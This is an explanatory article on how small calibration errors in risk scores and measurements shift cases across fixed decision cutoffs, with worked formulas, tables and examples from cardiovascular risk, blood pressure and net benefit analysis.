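# How small calibration errors move cases across a fixed cutoff, in risk scores and AI capability tests

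## Risk scores, calibration and cutoffs

A risk score is a number that expresses how likely or how severe an outcome is for a particular case. Doctors, lenders and public agencies often make decisions by comparing this score with a fixed cutoff. They act on cases that score at or above the cutoff and not on the others.

Suppose doctors are deciding whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to two 55-year-old Americans without heart disease or diabetes. From routine health information, the PREVENT equations estimate that one patient has a 4.9% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years and the other a 5.1% risk. The current guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA, 2026) classes a risk from 3% to just under 5% as borderline and a risk from 5% to just under 10% as intermediate. It recommends drug treatment from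 5% upward and only consideration of it between 3% and 5%, according to the physician Levin-Scherz (2026) in *New guidelines expand use of drugs to lower cholesterol*. Treatment is therefore recommended for the second patient but only considered for the first, although their risks differ by just two cases per 1,000 people over ten years (51 versus 49).

Any cutoff produces a jump of this kind, even when every score is exactly right. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, object to cutoffs for this reason ("threshold" is the usual word for a cutoff in medicine). They prefer to show patients the number when there is time to discuss it, but accept the need for groups tied to actions in emergency medicine. Slightly wrong scores create a different problem. If PREVENT read 0.2 percentage points too high for everyone, the patient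 at 5.1% would have a true risk of 4.9% and would cross the cutoff only because of the error.

### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely a score matches what it is meant to measure. A predicted probability should match how often the event happens. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should go on to have the event, and of 100 people at 30%, about 30 should. A single person either has the event or does not, so calibration can only describe a group.

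Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The first requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate, which is too weak for anyone who uses a cutoff. Suppose everyone in a population has a true risk of 10%, and an equation gives half of them 2% and the other half 18%. The average is correct, but with a cutoff of 15%, the equation wrongly puts half the population above the cutoff. The second level also requires that predictions not be too extreme or too modest overall. The third, which they call moderate calibration, requires the predicted risk to match the observed event rate at each value of the predicted risk, and this is the level that matters at a cutoff. The fourth requires the same match within every possible combination of patient characteristics, which they dismiss as utopian.

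Measuring instruments are also calibrated, but their readings are not probabilities. A laboratory checks an analyser against a reference sample of known value. If the sample contains 10.0 mg of calcium per decilitre and five readings are 10.1, 10.3, 10.2, 10.1 and 10.3, the average is 10.2, so the analyser has a bias of +0.2 mg per decilitre. AI developers also apply cutoffs to the results of capability tests. Those results, such as the share of tasks a model solves, are not probabilities of harm, so calibration has to mean the same thing for these tests as it does for instruments.

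The scatter of the five readings around 10.2 is random error. Averaging more readings reduces random error but not the bias. Near a cutoff, random error moves some people above it and others below it. These movements only partly cancel in the total, because there are usually more people just below a high cutoff than just above it. A bias of +0.2 shifts everyone's reading upward, so it moves people across the cutoff in only one direction.

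### Why a good ranking does not help

Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who will have the event above people who will not. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change when an error leaves that order intact. The table below shows this with five people. The first set of scores is well calibrated, the second set doubles each score, and the cutoff is 10%.

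| Person | Calibrated score | Crosses 10%? | Doubled score | Crosses 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | no | 4% | no |
| B | 4% | no | 8% | no |
| C | 6% | no | 12% | yes |
| D | 9% | no | 18% | yes |
| E | 14% | yes | 28% | yes |

Both sets of scores rank A to E in the same order. If D is the only one who has the event, D outranks three of the other four people, so the AUC is 0.75 for both sets. But doubling the calibrated scores increases the number of people who cross the cutoff from one to three.

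The same effect appears on a large scale with two British heart risk equations. Van Calster and colleagues report a comparison of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham in 2 million patients. QRISK2 was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.771, while Framingham overestimated risk and had an AUC of 0.776. At the 20% cutoff then in use, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham 206. This comparison isolates calibration less cleanly than the table does, because the two equations do not rank men identically. Still, choosing by AUC would have favored Framingham, which selected nearly twice as many men.

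### Intercept and slope

Statisticians describe the common forms of miscalibration with two numbers. They take a group of people whose predicted risks and outcomes are both known and fit the logistic recalibration model, which goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958:

logit P(Y) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here P(Y) is the actual probability of the event, and the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A perfectly calibrated score gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1.

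The intercept, a, shows whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. The R package CalibrationCurves, available on CRAN, estimates a with b fixed at 1, so that a measures only this overall error. Everyone's actual odds then equal their predicted odds multiplied by the same factor, e^a. A negative a means the risks are overestimated, and a positive a means they are underestimated. Russell (2020), in *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines*, gives the example of a heart risk equation under which only 6% of the people with a score of 10% have the event, which corresponds to an a of about −0.55. The doubled scores in the table correspond to values of a between −0.7 and −0.9, depending on the person.

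A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close to the middle. The effect of a wrong slope on decisions depends on the cutoff. Suppose the slope and intercept, estimated together this time, are b = 0.7 and a = −0.66. People with a predicted risk of 30% then have an actual risk of 22%, people at 3% have 4.3%, and people at 10% have exactly 10%. Too many people cross a cutoff of 20%, and too few cross a cutoff of 5%. At a cutoff of 10%, the same people cross as would with correct scores, even though almost every score is wrong.

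The two faults often occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe an equation for diagnosing obstructive coronary artery disease in patients with chest pain, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, they found an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. The intercept means that predicted odds were nearly three times too high overall. One would have expected the equation to underestimate risk, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than at the original centres (31%). Comparing event rates between two places is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk.

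Van Calster and colleagues warn that a calibration curve (observed frequency plotted against predicted risk) can deviate from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1.

### Where miscalibration comes from

The most common cause of miscalibration is using a score on a new population. A given disease may be more common among patients at university hospitals than at regional ones, and an equation built at a university hospital will then tend to overestimate risk at a regional one. This happens because the equation's inputs usually capture only part of the difference between the two groups of patients.

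Calibration can also worsen over time, even if nobody has made a mistake. Over roughly a decade, European fertility clinics transferred fewer embryos per treatment and got better at freezing the rest. Van Calster and colleagues name both changes as reasons why an equation for the chance of a live birth may lose its calibration.

Overfitting arises during development, when a developer tries too many candidate predictors, or too flexible an algorithm, on too little data. The resulting equation fits the random noise in that sample, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme and the calibration slope is below 1. Overfitting also reduces discrimination somewhat, which the other causes of miscalibration don't necessarily do.

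The last common cause is a difference in measurement. Laboratories use different assay kits for the same blood marker, and two sonographers can judge the blood supply of the same tumour differently. If one hospital's readings of a predictor are systematically higher, all the risks calculated from them shift and become miscalibrated.

### Where a cutoff comes from

Some cutoffs follow from an argument about harm and benefit. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the argument its standard form in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the model is deliberately simple. The patient either has one illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide whether to treat without knowing if the patient is ill. Treatment brings a net benefit B to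 a patient who has the illness and a harm H to one who does not.

If the probability of illness is p, treatment gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when p / (1 − p) = H / B. The value of p at which this happens is the rational cutoff t, and so

t / (1 − t) = H / B

or, solved for the cutoff, t = H / (H + B). A cutoff of 50% makes the two errors equally bad. A cutoff of 10% implies that the benefit of a correct treatment is nine times the harm of a needless one, and at 7.5%, an earlier American cutoff for statins, Russell puts the ratio at 12.3. The same ratio serves as the weight on false positives in net benefit, a measure of what decisions at a given cutoff are worth.

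*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds for treatment. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Wynants and colleagues apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for a needless operation on a benign tumour. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 and H is 5, which gives a cutoff of 5/85, or about 6%. The cutoff that minimised the number of errors in their data was higher, at 31%, because counting errors treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad. Lowering the cutoff from 31% to 6% reduces the share of cancers the model misses from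 12% to 2%, but raises the share of benign tumours it flags from 15% to 39%.

Harms and benefits are rarely known this well. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) therefore start with the patient's risk and calculate how much worse failing to treat must be than treating needlessly to justify treatment. They consider a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat would be at least (1 − 0.06) / 0.06, or about 16, times as bad as treating needlessly. A doctor can judge that failing to treat is not that much worse without putting a figure on either harm.

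Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, argue that the rule can give the wrong cutoff when a treatment prevents the event that defines the disease, as with a blood clot that may recur. Their replacement divides the harm of treatment by the fraction of events it prevents. For a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks and harms every patient by the equivalent of 1% of a heart attack, the cutoff is 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%. The original rule also gives 4% here, as long as the drug's harm is subtracted from B (0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24). So for a score that predicts a future event, the main risk is forgetting that subtraction.

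Calibration is the more serious condition. The rule compares t with a true probability, but the doctor has only a score. In Russell's example, the cutoff is 7.5%, so people with a predicted risk of 10% all receive statins even though their actual risk is 6%. By the guideline's weights, treating 100 of them brings about 74 units of benefit (6 × 12.3) and 94 units of harm.

Many cutoffs in use are not derived this way. Wynants and colleagues complain that researchers often pick whichever value optimises a statistical criterion in one dataset, though another sample would have yielded another value. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that guideline committees also weigh the burden of disease, the alternatives to treatment and the uncertainty of the estimates. Committees do not always agree. After the American heart associations lowered their cutoffs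 for preventive treatment in 2013, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force set a higher one. A calibration error still changes who crosses such a cutoff, but it is harder to say how much harm the error does, because nobody has stated how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other.

When capacity limits admissions, only the ranking of scores matters. A clinic with two places that takes the two highest scores will admit D and E from the table even if all the scores are doubled. But if the clinic adopts a fixed cutoff of 9% because that cutoff filled its two places last year, doubling the scores makes C qualify too.

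## How many cases cross when a score is slightly off

Doubling the scores of five people brought two more of them over a cutoff of 10%, because two of the five had correct scores between 5% and 10%. With any number of people, the extra crossings come from cases just below the cutoff, so their number depends on the size of the error and how many cases lie in that region.

### The strip below the cutoff

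Take N cases with correct scores, and let F(x) be the share of them that score below x. Then N × [1 − F(t)] cases cross a cutoff t. Now add the same error, δ, to every score. A case crosses if its correct score is at least t − δ, and N × [1 − F(t − δ)] cases meet that condition. The exact change is the difference between the two numbers:

extra crossings = N × [F(t) − F(t − δ)]

This is the number of cases whose correct scores lie in the strip between t − δ and t. If the strip is narrow, the cases lie almost evenly across it. Their number is then about the width of the strip multiplied by f(t), the density at the cutoff, which is the share of cases per unit of score:

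extra crossings ≈ N × f(t) × δ

For example, if 2% of people fall within each millimetre of mercury (mmHg) of blood pressure around a cutoff, a device that reads 3 mmHg too high moves about 6% of all people across it. Dividing by the number of cases that crossed before the error gives the relative increase:

relative increase ≈ δ × f(t) / [1 − F(t)]

The derivation also shows that raising every score by δ has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by δ. The effective cutoff is t − δ, the true value at which a miscalibrated score reaches the stated cutoff t. Klee (1995), in *Analytic Performance Goals Based on Direct Effect of Analytic Bias on Medical Classification Decisions*, makes this point about laboratory tests: if the calcium limit is 10.2 mg per decilitre, an analyser that reads 0.3 too high has the same effect as lowering the limit to 9.9.

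The same arithmetic applies when a population's true values shift and the instrument stays the same. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) compared adults from 52 populations in 32 countries. A population's average blood pressure correlated at 0.85 with its share of people at or above 140 mmHg, and its average alcohol intake correlated at 0.97 with its share of heavy drinkers. The paper concludes that such distributions move up and down as a whole. A clinic that suddenly sees more patients above the cutoff therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether its patients are sicker or its instrument reads too high.

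### Common and rare cutoffs

The table below applies the exact formula to 100,000 cases whose scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or SD, of 1). An error raises every score by 0.1 SD. The last column gives the approximate formula's estimate of the increase.

| Share that crosses with correct scores | Cutoff | Crossings with correct scores | Crossings after the error | Increase | Relative increase | N × f(t) × δ |
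|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50,000 | 53,983 | 3,983 | 8% | 3,989 |
| 5% | 1.645 | 5,000 | 6,119 | 1,119 | 22% | 1,031 |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 100 | 139 | 39 | 39% | 34 |

A small score error moves the most cases across the cutoff in the middle, where the density is highest. As a share of the cases already above the cutoff, however, the error moves the most across the rarest cutoff, because the few cases above it lie close to it. Cases above the 50% cutoff exceed it by 0.80 SD on average, compared with 0.42 SD for the 5% cutoff and 0.28 SD for the 0.1% cutoff. A strip 0.1 SD wide just below the 0.1% cutoff therefore holds many cases compared with the region above it.

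Blood pressure data show the same pattern. *Effects of systematic errors in blood pressure measurements on the diagnosis of hypertension* (Turner, Baker and Kam, 2004) fitted curves to readings from Canadian and British surveys and calculated how many more people would exceed various cutoffs if every reading were 5 mmHg too high. For diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, the number of people above the cutoff would rise by 102% at 85 mmHg, 132% at 90 and 166% at 95.

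For systolic pressure (the higher number), the same error of 5 mmHg increased the number of people classified as hypertensive by only 43%. One reason is that systolic pressure varies more from person to person, so an error of 5 mmHg is smaller relative to the spread. *Cardiovascular risk algorithms in primary care* (Grammer, Dressel and colleagues, 2019) reports an SD of 17.5 mmHg for systolic and 9.8 mmHg for diastolic pressure in German primary care patients. An error of 5 mmHg is therefore 0.29 SD for systolic pressure and 0.51 SD for diastolic pressure.

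Whether a shift in scores has a larger relative effect at cutoffs that few cases exceed depends on how quickly the upper tail of the distribution thins out. In an exponential distribution, each further unit of score removes the same fraction of the remaining cases, so a given upward shift increases the number of cases above any cutoff by the same percentage. If the tail is longer, as in a power law, the percentage increase gets smaller as the cutoff rises. Determining how sensitive a particular cutoff is therefore requires the actual distribution of scores around it.

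Errors in opposite directions also have unequal effects. Lowering all the scores in the table by 0.1 SD removes 949 of the 5,000 cases above the 5% cutoff, whereas raising them adds 1,119, because fewer cases lie within 0.1 SD above the cutoff than within 0.1 SD below it. *Blood Pressure Measurement Biases in Clinical Settings, Alabama, 2010–2011* quotes a 2002 report from the US National Institutes of Health with figures for diastolic pressures of 90 to 95 mmHg. According to that report, reading 5 mmHg too low would miss 21 million Americans with hypertension, and reading 5 mmHg too high would wrongly add 27 million.

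### Errors that vary with the score

Many errors are larger for some scores than for others. If such an error leaves the cases in the same order, it too is equivalent to a change in the cutoff. The equivalent cutoff is the true value at which the faulty score reaches t.

With a proportional error, a case with a true value x receives the score kx. It crosses if kx is at least t, so the effective cutoff is t/k. If an instrument reads 2% too high, a cutoff of 50 effectively becomes 49.0, a shift of about 1, and a cutoff of 200 becomes 196.1, a shift of about 4. Replacing δ with (k − 1) × t in the density formula gives an estimate of the extra crossings.

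Calibrating a laboratory analyser can introduce such errors. *The Impact of Calibration Error in Medical Decision Making* (Gallaher, Mobley and colleagues, 2004) describes a common method for measuring calcium. The analyser measures how much light a sample absorbs and converts absorbance into concentration using a straight line through two reference points, a zero-point solution and a calibrator of known concentration. If the zero point is correct but the calibrator's label is 2% too high, every reading is 2% too high. An error in the zero point alone affects samples near zero most and has no effect at the calibrator's concentration.

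When predicted risks have an intercept error, the odds of the effective cutoff are e^a times the odds of the cutoff t, where a is the calibration intercept. In Russell's heart risk example, a was −0.55, so a cutoff of 10% was effectively 6%. With the same intercept, a cutoff of 1% is effectively 0.58%, and a cutoff of 50% is effectively 37%.

A small intercept error a shifts the effective cutoff away from the stated cutoff t by about a × t × (1 − t). In percentage points, this shift is largest at a cutoff of 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. At low risks, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so an intercept error is nearly the same as a proportional error with k = e^(−a), which is 1.73 in Russell's example.

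When the slope b is also wrong, the effective cutoff t* follows from the recalibration model:

logit(t*) = a + b × logit(t)

With a = −0.66 and b = 0.7, a cutoff of 20% has an effective value of 16%, so too many cases cross it, and a cutoff of 5% has an effective value of 6.2%, so too few do. The error changes direction at the pivot, the risk at which the predicted and actual values agree. The pivot's logit is a / (1 − b), which is −2.2 here, or a risk of 10%. If the slope b is above 1, the directions reverse, so too few cases cross a cutoff above the pivot and too many cross one below it.

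If a model's slope is wrong but its average prediction is correct, its overestimates must balance its underestimates. The pivot, where predicted and actual risk match, therefore lies within the range of its predictions. A cutoff meant to select the few people at highest risk will usually be above this pivot, so too many people will cross it if the model's predictions are too extreme, as they tend to be after overfitting.

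Real scores can differ in less regular ways. Grammer and colleagues applied ten heart risk equations to the same patients and found that the results correlated well. But the gaps between the equations varied between high and low risks, partly because the equations predict different sets of events, and no single factor converts one equation's risks into another's.

### Random error also changes the count

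Because more people lie just below a high cutoff than just above it, random errors in the two directions do not fully cancel there. To calculate the difference that remains, one needs a more precise version of the density formula. An error of ε changes the expected number of crossings by about

N × [f(t) × ε − ½ × f′(t) × ε²]

where f′(t) is the slope of the density at the cutoff. Random errors differ from case to case, so the next step is to average over them. The average of ε is zero, and the average of ε² is the variance, σ². This assumes that the errors do not depend on the true scores. The first term disappears and leaves

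net change ≈ −½ × N × σ² × f′(t)

If the cutoff t is in the upper tail, where the density is falling, f′(t) is negative and random error increases the number of cases above the cutoff. If the cutoff is below the peak of the distribution, where the density is rising, random error reduces that number. At the peak, random error has almost no net effect.

If 100,000 cases have standard normal scores, 5,000 of them fall above the 5% cutoff. Shifting every score up by 0.1 adds 1,119 cases to that group, while random error with an SD of 0.1 adds only about 85. But the effect of random error grows roughly with the square of its SD, so an SD of 0.5 adds about 2,060 cases, a 41% increase over the original 5,000.

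Random error has little effect on how many cases cross a cutoff near the middle of a distribution, but it can have a large effect in the tail. This qualifies Klee's view that random error has only a minimal effect on the classification of patients. He points out that the random error of an assay and the natural variation between people combine as the sum of their squares. If the assay's SD is half that of the population, the total SD grows by only 12%. For normal scores, that increase would nearly triple the number of cases crossing the 0.1% cutoff, from 100 to 285 per 100,000. Klee's conclusion is safer for a limit that a laboratory derived from its own readings, because those readings already contained the assay's usual random error, so only a later increase in that error would change the count.

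### Net and gross changes

The net change is the number of cases that move above the cutoff minus the number that move below it. Gross reclassification is the sum of those two numbers. The next table compares the net and gross changes for an upward shift of 0.1 SD and for normally distributed random error with an SD of 0.1, again with 100,000 cases. The upward shift moves no cases below the cutoff, so its net and gross changes are equal.

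| Share that crosses with correct scores | Shift: moved up | Random error: moved up | Random error: moved down | Random error: net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,983 | 1,586 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,119 | 456 | 371 | +85 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 16 | 11 | +5 |

At the 50% cutoff, random error puts 3,172 cases on the wrong side but leaves the total unchanged, so someone who compares only the total with last year's would not notice. For small random errors, gross reclassification is about 0.8 × N × f(t) × σ. It grows in proportion to σ, whereas the net change grows in proportion to σ². Averaging four independent readings halves σ, which halves the number of misplaced cases and cuts the net change to a quarter.

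Biases can cancel in the same way if they differ between places. Suppose half the clinics in a country score people 0.1 SD too high and the other half 0.1 SD too low. At the 5% cutoff, the first group adds about 560 crossings per 100,000 people nationally and the second removes about 475. The national total rises by only about 85 per 100,000, even though every clinic's scores are biased.

Sakhuja, Jaeger and colleagues (2022), in *Potential impact of systematic and random errors in blood pressure measurement*, used an American health survey of 5,176 people to estimate how such errors change who is classified as having high blood pressure. They defined high blood pressure as at least 130 mmHg systolic or 80 mmHg diastolic. Among adults who were not taking blood pressure drugs, 32.0% had high blood pressure. Adding 5 mmHg to every systolic reading and 3.5 mmHg to every diastolic reading raised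 this share to 44.4%, and subtracting the same amounts lowered it to 21.9%. Random error with an SD of 15 mmHg for systolic and 7 mmHg for diastolic pressure changed the classification of 21.4% of these adults. That figure includes moves in both directions, which partly cancel, so the share with high blood pressure changes by less.

Leung, Hiremath and colleagues (2024) found the one-way movement that a pure shift should produce in a study of Canadian adults, *Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence*. When they added 5 mmHg to both readings, 1.27 million people, or 5.0% of adults, moved from normal to hypertensive, and nobody moved the other way. Subtracting 5 mmHg moved only about 25,000 people out of the hypertensive group, mainly because nearly 80% of Canadians with hypertension were already taking drugs for it, and the researchers counted anyone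 on such drugs as hypertensive regardless of the reading. The N in the density formula should therefore include only cases whose classification depends on the score.

Repeated testing can stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. In *The potential for overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis because of blood pressure variability*, Bell, Doust and colleagues (2021) simulated five annual checks for a million American adults with stable underlying blood pressure. They counted a person as hypertensive if any of the five systolic readings exceeded 130 mmHg. Among people with a true pressure of 120 to 129 mmHg, 26% crossed the cutoff at the first office check and 72% crossed it at least once in five checks. Among people with a true pressure of 130 to 139 mmHg, 32% were missed at the first check but fewer than 1% were missed at all five. Because a diagnosis of hypertension is usually for life,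 as Bell and colleagues note, mistaken diagnoses accumulate, while later checks catch almost everyone who was missed earlier.

Turner and Van Schalkwyk, in *Blood pressure variability causes spurious identification of hypertension in clinical studies* (2008), found that the same effect could distort the results of a drug trial. They simulated a million people with unchanging underlying systolic pressures between 130 and 139 mmHg and ordinary day-to-day variation. Under the criteria of TROPHY, a trial of the blood pressure drug candesartan, 76% of these people would be falsely diagnosed with hypertension at some point over 18 visits. Under highly conservative criteria, 27% still would be. The trial had appeared to show that the drug kept delaying hypertension for two years after patients stopped taking it. Turner and Van Schalkwyk argue that false diagnoses and a flawed study design can explain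 this result even if the drug had no lasting benefit.

### When the approximation fails

The density formula assumes that the density hardly changes across the strip. Large errors break this assumption, especially in the tail. If an error raises standard normal scores by one SD, the formula predicts 10,314 extra crossings per 100,000 cases at the 5% cutoff, but the true number is 20,951. At the 0.1% cutoff, it predicts 337 instead of about 1,730.

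Scaling up the effect of a small error can also give the wrong answer for errors of realistic size. Turner and colleagues found that reading diastolic pressure 1 mmHg too high adds at most 23% to the number of diagnoses. Multiplying by five would give at most 115% for a 5 mmHg error, but they calculated an increase of 132% at one cutoff and 166% at another. In the Canadian study, doubling the error from 5 to 10 mmHg more than doubled the share of adults wrongly classified as hypertensive, from 5.0% to 13.6%. For errors of this size, it is better to use the exact formula and count the cases in the strip.

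Some scores have only a few possible values. One of the ten equations that Grammer and colleagues compared gives just five different risks. Adding a small amount to such a score may move nobody across the cutoff, and adding slightly more may move everyone at the highest value below it. A density can't show how many cases will cross, so one has to count the cases at each value. The number that cross also depends on whether the error enters before or after rounding. A laboratory analyser's bias is already present when the result is rounded to one decimal place, so even a bias smaller than the rounding step changes how many results reach the limit.

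Cases can also bunch at the cutoff. Leung and colleagues advise against terminal digit preference, the habit of favouring certain final digits when recording blood pressure. If a nurse rounds every reading to the nearest ten, anyone from 135 mmHg upward is recorded as 140 or more, so a cutoff of 140 effectively becomes 135, even if the device is perfectly accurate. If someone later discovers that the device read 1 mmHg too high and subtracts 1 from all the records, everyone recorded at exactly 140 falls below the cutoff.

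The correct scores are usually unavailable, and so is their density f, but the density of the observed scores is often an adequate substitute. In *Understanding the Effect of Measurement Error on Quantile Regressions*, Chesher (2017) studies a related problem, in which random error affects an explanatory variable, and shows that using the density of the observed values leaves the approximation error at the same order of magnitude. For a known upward shift of δ, no approximation is needed. The cases that crossed only because of the error are exactly those with observed scores of at least t but less than t + δ. If a clinic learns that its device reads 5 mmHg too high, the patients who crossed a cutoff of 140 by mistake are those with recorded readings from 140 to just under 145.

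## What wrong crossings cost

The harm done when a patient crosses a cutoff by mistake depends on how far the patient's true risk is from the cutoff. If a treatment is worth giving at a risk of 10% or more, a patient whose true risk is 9.9% loses almost nothing by receiving it, while a patient at 2% loses much more. A measure called net benefit accounts for this difference, which a count of mistaken crossings leaves out.

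### Net benefit and the two defaults

At a cutoff t, the formula is

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

TP (true positives) is the number of people who cross the cutoff and have the event, FP (false positives) is the number who cross and do not have it, and N is the total number of people. The weight t / (1 − t) is the ratio of harm to benefit that the cutoff t implies. At a cutoff of 10%, nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

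*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker. Of every 100 such men, 10 have high-grade prostate cancer, and a second test could help decide who needs a biopsy. The test is positive for 4 of the 10 men with cancer and 9 of the other 90. For a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, the cutoff is 10% and the test's net benefit is (4 − 9 × 1/9) / 100 = 0.03. Using the test is therefore as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

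Counting mistakes would instead favor doing no biopsies, which makes 10 mistakes (all missed cancers), while the test makes 15 (6 missed cancers and 9 needless biopsies). Counting mistakes implies a cutoff of 50%, but it is still common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, had a language model review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, was the most common measure at two of the three.

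Doctors and patients weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy differently, so they have different cutoffs. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a method for handling this in *Decision curve analysis*. Researchers plot net benefit at every reasonable cutoff and compare the curve with two defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one has a net benefit of 0. Treating everyone has a net benefit of (π − t) / (1 − t), where π is the event rate and t is the cutoff, so it is better than treating no one when the cutoff is below the event rate and worse when it is above. If a test or score does worse than either default, patients would be better off if doctors ignored it.

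| Cutoff | Net benefit of the second test | Biopsy for everyone | Biopsy for no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 35% | −0.008 | −0.385 | 0 |

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a test or score beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among people above the cutoff is higher than t. It beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among people below the cutoff is lower than t. In the example, 4 of the 13 men with a positive test have cancer (31%), as do 6 of the 87 men with a negative test (6.9%), so the test is worth using at any cutoff between 6.9% and 31%.

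### Why the cost grows with the square of the error

To find the cost of a calibration error, start with one person whose true risk is p. Treating that person produces a true positive with probability p and a false positive with probability 1 − p. The average gain, in true positives, is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The gain is zero when p equals t, because treating and not treating are equally good at the cutoff. Just below it, treatment does slightly more harm than good.

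Now suppose the scores are too high, so that the effective cutoff is t − δ. The people who cross by mistake have true risks between t − δ and t. If g(t) is the density of true risk at the cutoff, they make up about g(t) × δ of the population. Their risks lie roughly evenly across the strip, so on average they are δ/2 below the cutoff and lose δ / (2(1 − t)) each. Multiplying the two gives

loss per person in the population ≈ g(t) × δ² / (2(1 − t))

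The total harm grows with the square of δ, because the number of misplaced people grows in proportion to δ and the people added by a larger error are further from the risk at which treatment is worthwhile. The same formula holds when scores are too low, because people with true risks between t and t + δ then miss a treatment that would have helped them slightly.

The next table applies the formula to 100,000 people at a cutoff of 10%, with 4,000 people in each percentage point of risk near the cutoff. The last column expresses the loss as a number of needless treatments, counting nine as equal to one true positive.

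| Error in percentage points | People misplaced | Cost in true positives | Cost in needless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 22 | 200 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 89 | 800 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 356 | 3,200 |

With an error of 2 points, the 8,000 misplaced people have an average risk of 9%, so about 720 of them will have the event and 7,280 will not. At nine false positives to one true positive, the 7,280 false positives cancel out 809 true positives, which leaves a net loss equivalent to 89 true positives. An error of 4 points is realistic, since Russell's heart risk equation turned a cutoff of 10% into an effective cutoff of 6%. Halving that error would halve the number of misplaced people and reduce the loss by three quarters.

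Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total number of crossings while still reducing the number of true positives. If half of all clinics score people 2 points too high and the other half 2 points too low, the national number of crossings stays the same. But 8,000 people per 100,000 are still on the wrong side of the cutoff, and 89 true positives are still lost. For random error with a standard deviation of σ, σ² replaces δ² in the formula. If scores have both a bias and random error, the loss of true positives depends on δ² + σ².

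Errors far from the cutoff do no harm because they do not change any decisions. A person with a true risk of 40% is above a 10% cutoff whether the score is 30% or 50%. This is why *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* describes net benefit as especially sensitive to miscalibration near the cutoff, even though each person there stands to lose little from a wrong decision.

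*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) gives a more general version of the result for a cutoff of 50%. Suppose that no estimated probability is wrong by more than δ, and that the share of cases with true probabilities within δ of the cutoff is at most C × δ^α. The miscalibrated score then increases the share of wrong classifications by at most 2C × δ^(1+α). When the density at the cutoff is finite, α is 1 and the bound is quadratic in δ. When cases bunch near the cutoff, α can be as low as 0, and the bound is then only linear.

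With a coarse score, a slightly larger error can cause a much larger loss. If 8,000 people share a correct score of 9% and the cutoff is 10%, overestimating the score by 0.9 points causes no loss, but overestimating it by 1 point moves all of them across the cutoff, for a net loss equivalent to 89 true positives.

### When a score does worse than no score

If the error is large enough, its harm exceeds the entire benefit of using the score. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to find out when this happens. They combined event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% with six levels of discrimination (AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998) and simulated 500,000 people for each combination. Each person had a single predictor that followed one bell curve among people with the event and another among people without it, so each person's true risk was known exactly. They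 then distorted these risks by changing the calibration intercept (from −2 to 2) or the slope (from 0.25 to 2), which left the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

Miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Scores that overestimated risk did worse than treating no one at some cutoffs above the event rate, and scores that underestimated risk did worse than treating everyone at some cutoffs below it. The table below gives exact values for one simulated setting with an event rate of 20%, an AUC of 0.76 and an intercept of −1, which means the predicted odds are 2.7 times too high.

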